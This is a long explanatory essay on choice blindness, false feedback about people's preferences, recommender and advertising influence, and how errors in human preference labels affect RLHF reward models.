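In their online experiment, Rieznik and colleagues found that participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change them. The researchers call this unconscious detection, but lower confidence is weak evidence that participants sensed the deception. The computer always moved answers to just past the middle of the scale, and people are usually less confident of mild opinions than of strong ones. Participants were also probably already less sure of the answers whose alteration they missed.

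Hall and colleagues resist concluding that people who defend the opposite of an answer they gave minutes earlier had no real opinion, or that the survey failed to measure it. The first conclusion would mean that about half of their participants had no real views on some of the most debated moral issues in Sweden, and the second would discredit many ordinary surveys. Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers suggests a less drastic explanation, that a false record reminds people of considerations they already held on the other side. The same account would explain why some of the unaltered answers in Strandberg and colleagues' study had also moved to the other side of the scale a week later.

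So far, the evidence consists of ratings, stated voting intentions and the arguments people gave when a researcher asked for them. Researchers could more easily tell whether opinions had really changed if they also observed what people did. For example, some weeks after altering participants' answers, they could invite them to sign a petition or give money to a campaign, with no sign that the request was connected to the survey.

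## Can people be told openly what they like?

The experiments with swapped photographs and altered forms relied on people accepting a false record of what they had just done. Other researchers have instead told people about their own tastes, often falsely. People can't detect a false description by remembering their last answer, but they can decide that it doesn't fit them.

### A false heartbeat

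In 1966, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed male students slides of nude women while playing recorded heartbeats that the men believed were their own. He had taped a microphone to each man's chest and told him to ignore the sounds. The recorded heartbeat sped up for half the slides, and the men later rated the women in those slides as more attractive than the others. In this and later experiments, the preference lasted for up to five weeks.

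The men's real heart rates probably had little effect on their preferences. In a 1979 experiment with 12 men, real heart rates generally fell after a slide appeared, whatever the feedback indicated, but the eight men who believed the feedback still preferred the slides that had supposedly excited them. Valins suggested that men who think they hear their heart speed up look for something in the picture to explain it, and so persuade themselves that the woman is attractive. They may find good points that are really there, which would explain why the preference tended to survive when he later told men that the sounds were fake.

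A racing heart can be a sign of disgust as well as attraction. Parkinson and Manstead, in *An examination of the roles played by meaning of feedback*, played pulsing sounds to 43 students looking at pictures of skin diseases. The students found the pictures more unpleasant when the sounds had sped up. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, used pictures of animals and a tone that sometimes rose in pitch. In general, a rising tone made pleasant pictures seem more pleasant and unpleasant ones more unpleasant. People therefore seem to use the feedback to judge how strongly they are reacting, and decide for themselves whether the reaction is good or bad. But in both experiments the researchers told only some of the students that the sound came from their own bodies. Part of the effect may have come from hearing any sound change while looking at a picture.

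The men may also have guessed what Valins wanted. Beck, Elliott and colleagues (1988), in *False physiological feedback and emotion*, examined this possibility in four experiments. They got the usual effect with only five seconds of feedback, which earlier researchers had thought too short for people to search a slide for the cause of their excitement. They also tried tourist scenery instead of people, and false information about blinking instead of heartbeats. The effect appeared under many conditions that did not seem to meet its supposed requirements. If so many different signals can raise a picture's rating, people may be responding partly to the experimenter's emphasis on that picture.

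Evidence from behaviour is mixed. Valins and a colleague reported that people who heard a calm false heartbeat while looking at slides of snakes were later less inclined to avoid a real snake. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* describes a partial replication that added an untreated group and found no significant differences between groups on any measure of fear.

### A childhood love of asparagus

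Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008), in *Asparagus, a Love Story*, gave people a more specific claim about their taste. In their first experiment, 128 students at the University of California, Irvine, rated how likely they were to have had various food experiences before age ten. One item was "Loved asparagus the first time you tried it". A week later, the researchers gave each student a profile that a computer had supposedly generated from their answers. Every profile included the same three statements, one of which was that the student had disliked spinach as a child. About half of the profiles added that the student had loved cooked asparagus, and the students who received these imagined where this might have happened and who was with them.

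The researchers left out students who already thought they had probably loved asparagus. This left 46 who got the false statement and 51 who did not. On a scale from 1 to 8, confidence in having loved asparagus rose by 2.6 points in the first group and by 0.2 in the second. The researchers counted 22 of the 46 as believers, because their confidence had risen and they now said they either remembered loving asparagus or believed they had.

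Believers rated their liking for asparagus at 6.1 out of 8 on average, against 3.8 in the comparison group, which had read nothing about it. They were also more interested in ordering it in a restaurant and willing to pay more for it in a shop. About a quarter of the comparison group said they would never buy asparagus, but none of the believers did. In a second experiment, with 103 students at the University of Washington, believers again liked asparagus more than the comparison group, but their interest in ordering it did not change significantly.

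### Did the belief create the liking?

The researchers decided at random who got the false statement in the first experiment, but the students effectively sorted themselves into believers and non-believers. Someone who already rather likes asparagus will find it easier to believe that they always have. In the second experiment, students also rated a photograph of asparagus from 1 to 8, and their ratings show how much this sorting matters:

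| | How appetising | How disgusting |
|---|---|---|
| Got the statement and believed it | 5.10 | 1.81 |
| Got the statement and did not believe it | 2.63 | 3.84 |
| Everyone who got the statement | 3.93 | 2.77 |
| Comparison group | 4.00 | 3.24 |

The third row averages the first two, weighted by the number of people in each, and is the fairer comparison. Students who got the statement found asparagus no more appetising than the comparison group did, and only slightly less disgusting. If the statement had raised believers' ratings by 1.1 points and not changed anyone else's, the whole group would have averaged about 4.6 for how appetising asparagus looked. But non-believers scored well below the comparison group, most likely because the people who rejected the statement were those who disliked asparagus.

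With groups this small, the statement could still have raised the average by nearly a point. But Laney and colleagues found no significant difference between the whole groups in liking or intended eating in either experiment. They take this as evidence that people have to believe the statement for it to work, since merely associating asparagus with a pleasant thought would have affected everyone. They also note that believers did not differ significantly from the comparison group on measures taken beforehand, but groups of 20 to 50 people can differ noticeably without the difference being significant.

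A better test would compare believers with people who would have believed the statement if they had received it. The comparison group probably included many such people. In the first experiment, 20 of the 51 people in that group said they remembered loving asparagus or believed they had, although nobody had suggested it to them.

Believers may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the first experiment, Laney and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling students that the study was about food and personality. In both experiments, they hid asparagus among many other foods. Believers scored no higher than non-believers on a questionnaire that measures how much people try to make a good impression, and in the first experiment the students with high scores became less convinced by the statement than those with low scores. This is some evidence against the objection,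 but people who don't generally try to make a good impression might still go along with a profile that an experimenter has just given them.

Researchers have more evidence about false bad experiences. In earlier experiments, members of the same group told people that dill pickles or hard-boiled eggs had made them ill as children. In the pickle group, 25% believed this, as did 31% of the egg group, and these believers reported liking the food less. Mantonakis (2013) lists several studies of this kind, including some in which people ate less of the food. In one of them, Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) told people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. Those who came to believe it ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches soon afterwards and four months later.

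Sorting could explain part of this result too, if people who already disliked egg salad were more likely to believe the story. The result also may not apply to pleasant experiences, because one good meal rarely has as lasting an effect as one illness, which can put someone off a food for years. Laney and colleagues had been unsure whether a false memory of loving a food would influence people similarly.

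### Predicted ratings

Many websites tell people what they will like. A recommender system predicts how much someone will enjoy a film, for example, from ratings that they and other people have given, and may display the prediction as a number of stars. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether these predictions influence the ratings people give afterwards. They asked users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, to rate films again. Sami (2009), in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, reports that users repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the site displayed an accurate prediction. When the researchers raised or lowered the displayed prediction, users' ratings moved in the same direction. Users could sometimes tell that predictions had been manipulated.

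These users were remembering films that they might have seen long before, so the number may have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, asked people to rate things they had only just seen. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of their own rating, which was either 1.5 or 4.5. For some, the researchers added that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The average ratings were:

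| | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Seen after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Seen before the episode, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The difference in the first row corresponds to a *d* of 0.71. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. It can't have changed the experience of watching for people who saw it only afterwards, so it probably influenced how they turned that experience into a rating.

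In the second experiment, 197 people first rated shows they knew, and a real recommender system then predicted how much they would like one they had never seen. The researchers displayed this prediction accurately to some people and moved it up or down by 1.5 points for others. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, with predictions that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 points either way. One way to compare the three experiments is to treat each rating as a mixture:

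rating = (1 − *k*) × own opinion + *k* × number shown,

where *k* is how far people move towards the number. The results imply a *k* of about 0.23 for the first experiment, 0.17 for the second and 0.35 for the jokes. With a *k* of 0.23, someone who would otherwise have given the comedy 3 stars gives it about 3.3 after seeing a prediction of 4.5. In the third experiment, people moved further the more the researchers had altered the prediction, as the formula implies. Individuals varied widely, however, and a few tended to move away from the altered number.

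### Anchoring on a number

These ratings could have moved because of anchoring, a general habit of starting from whatever number is in front of you and not adjusting far enough away from it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number influenced their estimates, even though it had nothing to do with the answer. A person who sees a predicted rating of 4.5 may anchor on it in the same way, without learning anything about their taste. Alternatively, they may accept the prediction as a description of themselves and conclude that they enjoy this sort of comedy.

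Adomavicius and colleagues argue that the effect can't be purely numerical, because it depended on how reliable the system seemed. Describing the prediction as tentative reduced the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions from 0.70 to 0.25 points, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. But that reduction of 0.45 points has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance. People may also have felt freer to disagree with a system that the researchers had described as unfinished.

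Changing how the prediction is displayed gives clearer evidence. If people anchor on a number, they should be influenced most when the prediction and their answer use the same kind of scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants similarly priced a gamble by starting from the amount they could win. In later experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions graphically reduced the effect but did not remove it (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*). Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* reports that the effect was particularly strong when people saw a precise value, such as a percentage or a mark out of ten. Anchoring on a number therefore seems to account for part of the effect. The rest could come from people trusting the prediction, though people can also anchor on a picture.

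If people accept a prediction as a description of themselves, it should also influence their later choices. For example, they might choose another comedy of the same kind a week later, when no prediction is shown. If the prediction acts only as an anchor, it should mainly affect the rating they are giving at the time.

### Advertisements as labels

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) proposed in *An Audience of One* that people can read an advertisement as a description of themselves if they know that a company chose it based on their online behaviour. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics" (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). The researchers told some students that the advertisement matched their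 browsing, told others that it matched characteristics such as their age and gender, and gave a third group no explanation.

All the students saw the same advertisement, but those who thought it reflected their browsing were the most likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and the most likely to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought the company had targeted their age and gender were no more interested than those who got no explanation, so believing that an advertisement was aimed at them was not enough to produce this effect.

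Interest in the voucher alone would be weak evidence that students had changed their view of themselves. They might reasonably have trusted a restaurant recommendation based on their browsing, as they would a friend's. That explanation is harder to apply to another experiment, in which people who thought that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product reflected their online behaviour saw themselves as greener and were more willing to give money to an environmental charity. Seeing themselves as someone who cares about the environment gives them a reason to donate that a prediction about one product does not. The researchers compare this with an older experiment in which people who had donated to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable".

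However, the label has to be believable. Targeted advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people who weren't interested in outdoor activities. *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, the researchers' own account in The Conversation, gives the example of someone who searches for fast food and microwave dinners, and who would probably dismiss an advertisement that implied a taste for fine dining. Someone who goes hiking now and then could more easily come to see themselves as outdoorsy. This suggests that labels mostly strengthen tendencies people already have, which fits the asparagus results, where the people who believed the profile were probably those who already leaned towards asparagus. But people can check a claim about their recent browsing more easily than one about what they ate at age five, so they may accept less plausible claims about their childhood.

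These effects may be less common outside the laboratory, where nobody explains why an advertisement has appeared. The advertising industry marks some targeted advertisements with a small blue triangle, but according to Ohio State University, surveys suggest that few people know what it means.

### Advice about candidates and dates

Ujué Agudo and Helena Matute compared open advice from an algorithm with repeated exposure in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021). Participants took a personality test and all received the same description of themselves, which was meant to make the algorithm seem perceptive. They then saw photographs of fictional political candidates in two of the four experiments, and of possible dates in the other two. In one experiment of each kind, the algorithm openly marked some of the people as highly compatible with the participant. In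 the other, it made no recommendation but showed some photographs more often.

Open advice made participants more willing to vote for the recommended candidates but did not make them more willing to date the recommended people. Repeated exposure influenced whom they wanted to date but not whom they would vote for. One possible reason is that people think a questionnaire can identify a politician who shares their values, but prefer to judge for themselves whom they find attractive. The difference between voting and dating may also be partly due to chance, because a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effects differ in size.

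Participants also didn't know the candidates and had little besides a photograph to judge them by. The Argentine voters in Rieznik and colleagues' online experiment knew both candidates well, which may be why a supposed algorithm's assessment of their opinions had so little effect.

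## Why would a belief about a past preference change the present one?

Voters who know both candidates well take little notice of an algorithm's assessment of their opinions, but people who have just compared two strangers' faces often change their choice after being shown one false record of what they chose. They may treat the record as evidence of what they like, or adjust their preference to justify the choice they think they made. They may also forget their real choice, or persuade themselves with reasons they invent while explaining the false choice.

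### Four explanations

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by looking at what they do. Someone who notices that he has taken a third helping of stew may conclude that he likes it. Under this self-perception theory, a man who believes he picked face B infers that he finds B attractive. Bem applied the theory to people whose feelings are weak or ambiguous, so a false record of a past choice should have little effect on a clear preference.

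Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance instead explains the change by discomfort. A man who preferred A but believes he chose B has two conflicting thoughts, and he can relieve the conflict by coming to like B more. Greenwald (1975) describes how dissonance and self-perception theory make opposite predictions about reminding people of their original attitude. If dissonance causes the change, the reminder should increase it, because the conflict becomes harder to ignore. If self-perception causes the change, the reminder should reduce it, because people then have a clearer feeling to judge by. Greenwald doubted that such tests could settle the dispute.

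In choice-blindness experiments, people who notice a swap remember their original preference, and their preferences change less than those of people who miss it. Self-perception could explain this difference, but so could a need to justify past choices. People who notice the swap also know that the record of their choice is false, so they have nothing to justify or to learn from.

It is also unclear which version of dissonance theory to test. Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, observed that later versions had replaced the need for consistency with a need to protect self-esteem. Picking the less attractive of two strangers hardly threatens anyone's self-esteem, so the later versions give little reason to expect the card trick to work. Festinger's original version, which relies on the need for consistency, gives more reason to expect it.

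The other two explanations don't depend on discomfort or on any inference about oneself. If people usually repeat a choice because they remember making it, a false memory will lead them to pick the option they didn't choose the first time. And if they have just listed a face's good points, they may like it more whether or not they think they chose it.

| Explanation | The change should be largest when | On learning that the record was false, people should |
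|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Their own feeling is weak or unclear | Go back to their old preference |
| Dissonance | The choice clearly conflicts with what they liked | Go back, since they have nothing to justify |
| Altered memory | The real choice is hard to remember | Go back if they can recover the real memory |
| Invented reasons | They have argued for the option | Keep much of the change, since the reasons may still seem good |

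### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

The idea that people invent reasons for their choices is much older than the card trick. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people look for a plausible cause, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

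In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

People also attribute their reactions to things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact, and students who had read the scene without it predicted almost the same effect. So the readers seem to have been guessing at the cause, much as an outsider would.

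*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue this research. Because researchers know what each person chose before the swap, they can identify some individual explanations as false. But an invented reason doesn't show that the preference itself is invented. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could be mistaken about why she likes a pair of stockings and still be right that she likes them.

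Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments on dissonance and self-perception, and found that in most of them people's behaviour or bodily responses changed while their reported feelings did not. In one, people with a poor reason for accepting a second round of electric shocks learned faster and showed weaker skin responses than people with a good reason, but did not report significantly less pain. Choice-blindness experiments mostly measure reports and hypothetical choices, so they could miss such a change. They could also detect a change in people's reports that doesn't affect anything else they do.

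### What people remember choosing

Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson tested memory directly in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (2015). Thirty-seven students chose between faces in 36 pairs on a computer, which swapped the chosen face in eight of the pairs. Students could report a swap by pressing a button to indicate that they actually preferred the other face, and they did so on 62.8% of the trials with a swap.

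After spending about 15 minutes on another task, the students saw one face from each pair next to a similar-looking new face. They picked the face they recognised and then said whether it was the one they had originally chosen.

| | Recognised the face | Correctly said whether they had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trials | 88.9% | 78.1% |
| Swaps they had reported | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Swaps they had not reported | 89.1% | 43.6% |

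The students had taken in the faces, since they remembered them equally well whether or not they had reported the swap, but they had mostly lost track of which one they chose. Comparing all the swapped pairs with all the ordinary ones is fairer, because students may have missed swaps in pairs they would have remembered badly anyway. Accuracy about the choice was 61.8% for swapped pairs, about 16 percentage points lower than for ordinary pairs.

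After a swap they had missed, students correctly remembered their choice 43.6% of the time, which Pärnamets and colleagues find striking because it is worse than guessing. With only about 110 trials, though, the true figure could be between 34% and 53%, so the students may have done no better or worse than guessing. If they had remembered the false choices as well as they remembered real ones, they would have been right only about 22% of the time. Missing a swap seems to have left them unsure what they had chosen, much as it left Johansson and colleagues' participants with almost no preference between the two faces.

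These results don't show that the altered memory changed anyone's preference, because the students never chose between the original pairs again. A changed preference could also alter the memory. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had written freely changed their attitudes, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new attitudes. A student who has come to like face B might similarly assume he chose it.

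A 2007 experiment by Henkel and Mather suggests how a false belief about a choice could raise liking. People chose between options such as two cars, each with good and bad features. A week later, the researchers told them which they had chosen, sometimes falsely. People then attributed more of the good features to the option they believed they had chosen, including features that had not been listed for either option. Because the false reminder came a week after the choice, it must have affected how people remembered the options rather than how closely they had studied them.

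However, accepting a swap does not always damage memory. In a 2014 experiment that Pärnamets and colleagues cite, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach gave people false feedback about their ratings of women's faces, and this did not affect how accurately they later recalled the ratings. Choosing with another person doesn't prevent choice blindness. When two people chose a flatmate together from photographs, they detected as few as 35% of the swaps and were more likely to switch their choice later.

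### Witnesses who read the wrong statement

With faces, researchers can't easily separate a change in memory from a change in taste. A witness to a crime is trying to remember a fact, so taste isn't involved. Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, showed 180 students a slideshow of a man stealing a woman's wallet. The students answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. Later they reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had moved by four points, and then answered the questions again.

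When students changed their answer to one of the altered questions, they moved towards the false record 81.5% of the time. On average, they moved about one point of the four. Cochran had told half of the students that the answers under review came from another participant, and these students moved just as far in the false direction. Another measure, which ignored the direction of the change, showed a stronger effect when students thought the record was someone else's.

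Self-perception can't explain why another person's answers would influence the students so much, because it describes how people learn from their own behaviour. The result makes more sense if the students wanted to know how tall the thief was. Another witness's answer comes from a separate look at him, while a student's own earlier answer mostly repeats what the student already remembers. With preferences, we would expect people's own earlier choices to have more influence, because another person's choice of face is much weaker evidence of one's own taste.

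*Memory blindness* (Cochran and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment of this kind and another about identifying a suspect. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) summarises the second. People watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. The researchers later showed some of them a different photograph as their choice and asked how they had made it. Over half didn't notice the swap. When they saw the six photographs again, 54% of those who hadn't noticed picked someone different, compared with 13% of those who had. Most who changed picked the man whose photograph they had been shown as their choice.

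People with a poor memory of the thief may have been more likely both to miss the swap and to change their answer even without one, so the gap between 54% and 13% probably exaggerates the effect of being fooled. Among everyone who saw the wrong photograph, including those who noticed the swap, 35% changed their answer, still significantly more than in the comparison group.

*This is the person you selected* (Sagana et al., 2014) describes a real case in which an official record named a different lineup member from the one the witness had identified. Neither the witness nor the solicitor objected at the time, and the solicitor found the mistake only two years later, while reviewing the tapes for an appeal.

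### When believing the record is reasonable

Records are usually right, so someone who gives weight to a false one may be reasoning well from bad evidence. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large an effect a false record can have on someone who reasons this way.

Suppose a woman looks at two faces again, and her impression favours A by 3 to 1, so she thinks there is a 25% chance that she really prefers B. A record then says that she chose B. People choose what they prefer with probability *c* = 0.85, and records are correct with probability *r* = 0.95. If she prefers B, the record could say B because she chose B and the record is correct, or because she chose A and the record is wrong:

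P(record says B, if she prefers B) = *cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) = 0.815.

If she prefers A, the same reasoning gives

P(record says B, if she prefers A) = (1 − *c*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*) = 0.185.

The record is therefore about 4.4 times as likely if she prefers B. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds for B, which were 1 to 3, by 4.4. The new odds are about 1.47 to 1, or a 60% chance that she prefers B. A less reliable record or a stronger impression would leave A ahead:

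| Her impression | Records are correct | Chance she prefers B, before the record | Chance she prefers B, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for A | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 3 to 1 for A | 60% | 25% | 31% |
| 10 to 1 for A | 95% | 9% | 31% |

In the first case, she should be about 90% sure that she chose B but only 60% sure that she prefers it. Even a perfectly reliable record would raise the 60% only to 65%, because people sometimes choose the option they like less. This may be why people accept so many false records but, on average, their preferences weaken rather than reverse.

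Several other results fit the calculation. People accept fewer alterations to answers they are confident about, as in the third row, and report more swaps when they doubt the researcher's competence, as in the second. A choice that gives no evidence of a person's tastes should not affect their preferences. Sharot and colleagues found no effect when a computer openly picked holiday destinations for participants, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic found none when participants chose an obviously better lottery. The calculation also implies that a true record should strengthen a preference. Taya and colleagues found this for choices that people explained, though explaining them may have contributed to the effect.

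Confidence is harder to explain. In the illustration, a correct record would leave the woman 93% sure that she prefers A, while the false record would leave her 60% sure that she prefers B. Yet Hall and colleagues' shoppers were about equally confident whether they had tasted the right jam or missed a swap. When people accept a false answer as their own, explaining it also seems to increase the change in their preference, although the explanation doesn't make the record more reliable. They may count the reasons they find as further evidence, but they should allow for having looked for reasons on only one side.

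A reasonable person should also abandon an inference on learning that its evidence was fake. The men in Valins's heartbeat experiments mostly didn't, which better fits the explanation based on invented reasons. Strandberg and colleagues revealed their trick only after the final ratings, so their experiments can't show whether the changes in political opinion would last once people knew about it.

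The calculation also assumes that the woman's present impression and her earlier choice are separate pieces of evidence. If both come from the same brief look at the faces, the record adds less evidence than calculated, and she should change her mind less.

### Is there a preference to recover?

Nick Chater, a psychologist who worked with the Lund group on some of these experiments, argues in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat* that people improvise their preferences when they need them rather than recalling stored ones, using what they have said and done before as precedents. If he is right, people treat a false record of their preferences as a precedent and follow it as they would a true one.

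People who get no false record choose the same face again 93% of the time, which suggests that they have a preference to consult. But they make the second choice soon after the first, so some of them may just remember what they picked. Two weeks after a swap, Taya and colleagues' participants had moved back towards the faces they really chose, which is better evidence for a lasting preference. If they were only following precedents, the false one should have counted at least as much as the real one, unless they forgot it sooner.

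Even so, a preference can last without being stored. Someone who always says that 17 plus 26 is 43 probably works it out each time. People may also respond similarly to a face each time they see it, without having stored how much they like it. The calculation about the two faces works whether or not preferences are stored, since "she prefers A" can mean that she would usually pick A if she had never seen the record.

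## What do these effects do to systems that learn preferences from people's answers?

Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, usually to guide a machine. Film sites do this to predict ratings, and AI companies do it to train chatbots. These systems observe only what people report liking, not what they actually like. If repeated exposure or a false record has changed what people report, the system learns the changed version.

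### From comparisons to scores

The best-known AI method for learning preferences from people's answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then ask annotators to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model scores many answers that no annotator has seen, so errors in the annotators' choices can affect much more than the pairs they judged.

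RLHF became famous with ChatGPT but is now only one stage of training. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. According to Lambert, preference training now mostly concerns style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, though developers have also used it for safety. People's stated preferences therefore matter most where there is no correct answer to check them against.

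The most common reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73.1% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95.3%. During training, each recorded choice adds a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the formula gave to that choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when an annotator picks A and 1.31 when an annotator picks B. If 73.1% of annotators pick A, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is exactly 1, so this is what the reward model should learn.

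In its usual form, the method assumes that:

- each answer has one fixed score, which is the same for every annotator;
- choices reflect the scores with random error;
- nothing else affects the choice, including the wording of the question and what annotators saw beforehand;
- each choice is independent of the others.

Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. But preference reversals, like those of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, violate the third assumption. Developers also usually record only which answer an annotator preferred, not how strongly, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

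### Random errors and one-sided ones

Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1, so that 73.1% of annotators choose A. If 30% of the choices then flip at random, A's share becomes

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 59.2%,

and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.37. It has underestimated the difference but still ranks A first. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the choices.

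Suppose that 30% of the choices go to B because annotators have seen B, or answers like it, many times. Only the other 70% depend on the scores, so A's share is 0.7 × 73.1%, or 51.2%, and the learned gap is about 0.05. If more than 31.6% of choices go to B for this reason, the system learns to rank B above A, and collecting more answers only makes it more certain of this wrong ranking.

| True gap | Share choosing A | Learned gap if 30% flip at random | Learned gap if 30% follow B | Share following B that reverses the order |
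|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 0.08 | −0.47 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 47.5% |

A 30% influence is large compared with Bornstein's average mere-exposure effect, which favours the more familiar item about 65 times in 100. That effect is worth about 0.6 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, so it would reduce a gap of 1 to about 0.4 and reverse only gaps smaller than 0.6. The effect on judgements of chatbot answers could be quite different.

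A developer can't tell from the choices alone which kind of error has occurred. If 51.2% of annotators choose A, the true gap between A and B may be 0.05 with no influence, or it may be 1 with influence leading 30% of annotators to choose B whatever they prefer. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs other information, such as the choices of people who had not seen B before.

### Annotators who explained the wrong answer

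*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness in the kind of task that RLHF relies on. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer from 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to give a reason. Four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

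The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Wu used AI models to classify the reasons people gave, and then checked the classifications by hand:

| What the annotator wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 21% |
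| Something too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

So people clearly argued for the wrong answer in only about a fifth of cases. One annotator picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet. Wu thinks people in the second row had some implicit memory of their choice. They may also not have reread an answer they had supposedly just picked. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so people probably noticed at least some of the swaps they didn't report.

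Annotators in Wu's experiment had already made their choice when the wrong answer appeared, so no label changed whether they missed the swap or kept quiet about it. Wu argues that the two are equivalent for RLHF because both produce the same corrupted data, but here neither corrupted any. The study shows that people seldom object to a false record of their judgement about a piece of text. Because Wu never asked them to choose again, it doesn't show whether the record changes that judgement, as it did with faces.

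Errors in recorded preferences could go uncorrected even if annotators had a chance to revise their choices. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people saw their earlier preferences between pairs of screen designs, gave their reasons in two or three sentences, and could change their minds. If a software fault had reversed some of those records, many people might have defended the design they had rejected instead of correcting the record. Wu describes a real fault of this kind, a scoring bug that picked the wrong answer in nearly half of all examples in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and went unnoticed for months. Even an accurate record might influence people who have to justify it, as it did for a while in Taya and colleagues' experiment.

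### Training on flipped labels

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model, using simulated errors rather than labels from the 50 annotators. Wu took about 160,800 pairs of answers from a public dataset, reversed a fixed share of the recorded preferences at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts about 23% for a true gap of 1, so these results are roughly what one would expect.

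Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer annotators preferred. With 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. Wu sees this as damage that the usual check fails to detect. The drop is small partly because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips shrink the gaps between scores but mostly preserve their order.

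To see whether the damage affected the choice of answers, Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same question, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% flipped they did not improve at all. This was inevitable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. Wu also warns that the scores that even the worst reward model gave its picks rose as the number of answers increased. But this would happen with any scoring rule, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

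For told preferences, the most relevant result is that the reward model learned almost nothing useful when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is worrying because people are easiest to mislead about their weak preferences. However, Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas an undetected swap in Johansson and colleagues' face experiment left people close to indifferent on average. Annotators misled in this way would give closer to random answers on close pairs, which should do less harm than reversing them all. Wu's reversals also never favoured one kind of answer over another, so they don't test what happens when annotators drift towards whatever is familiar.

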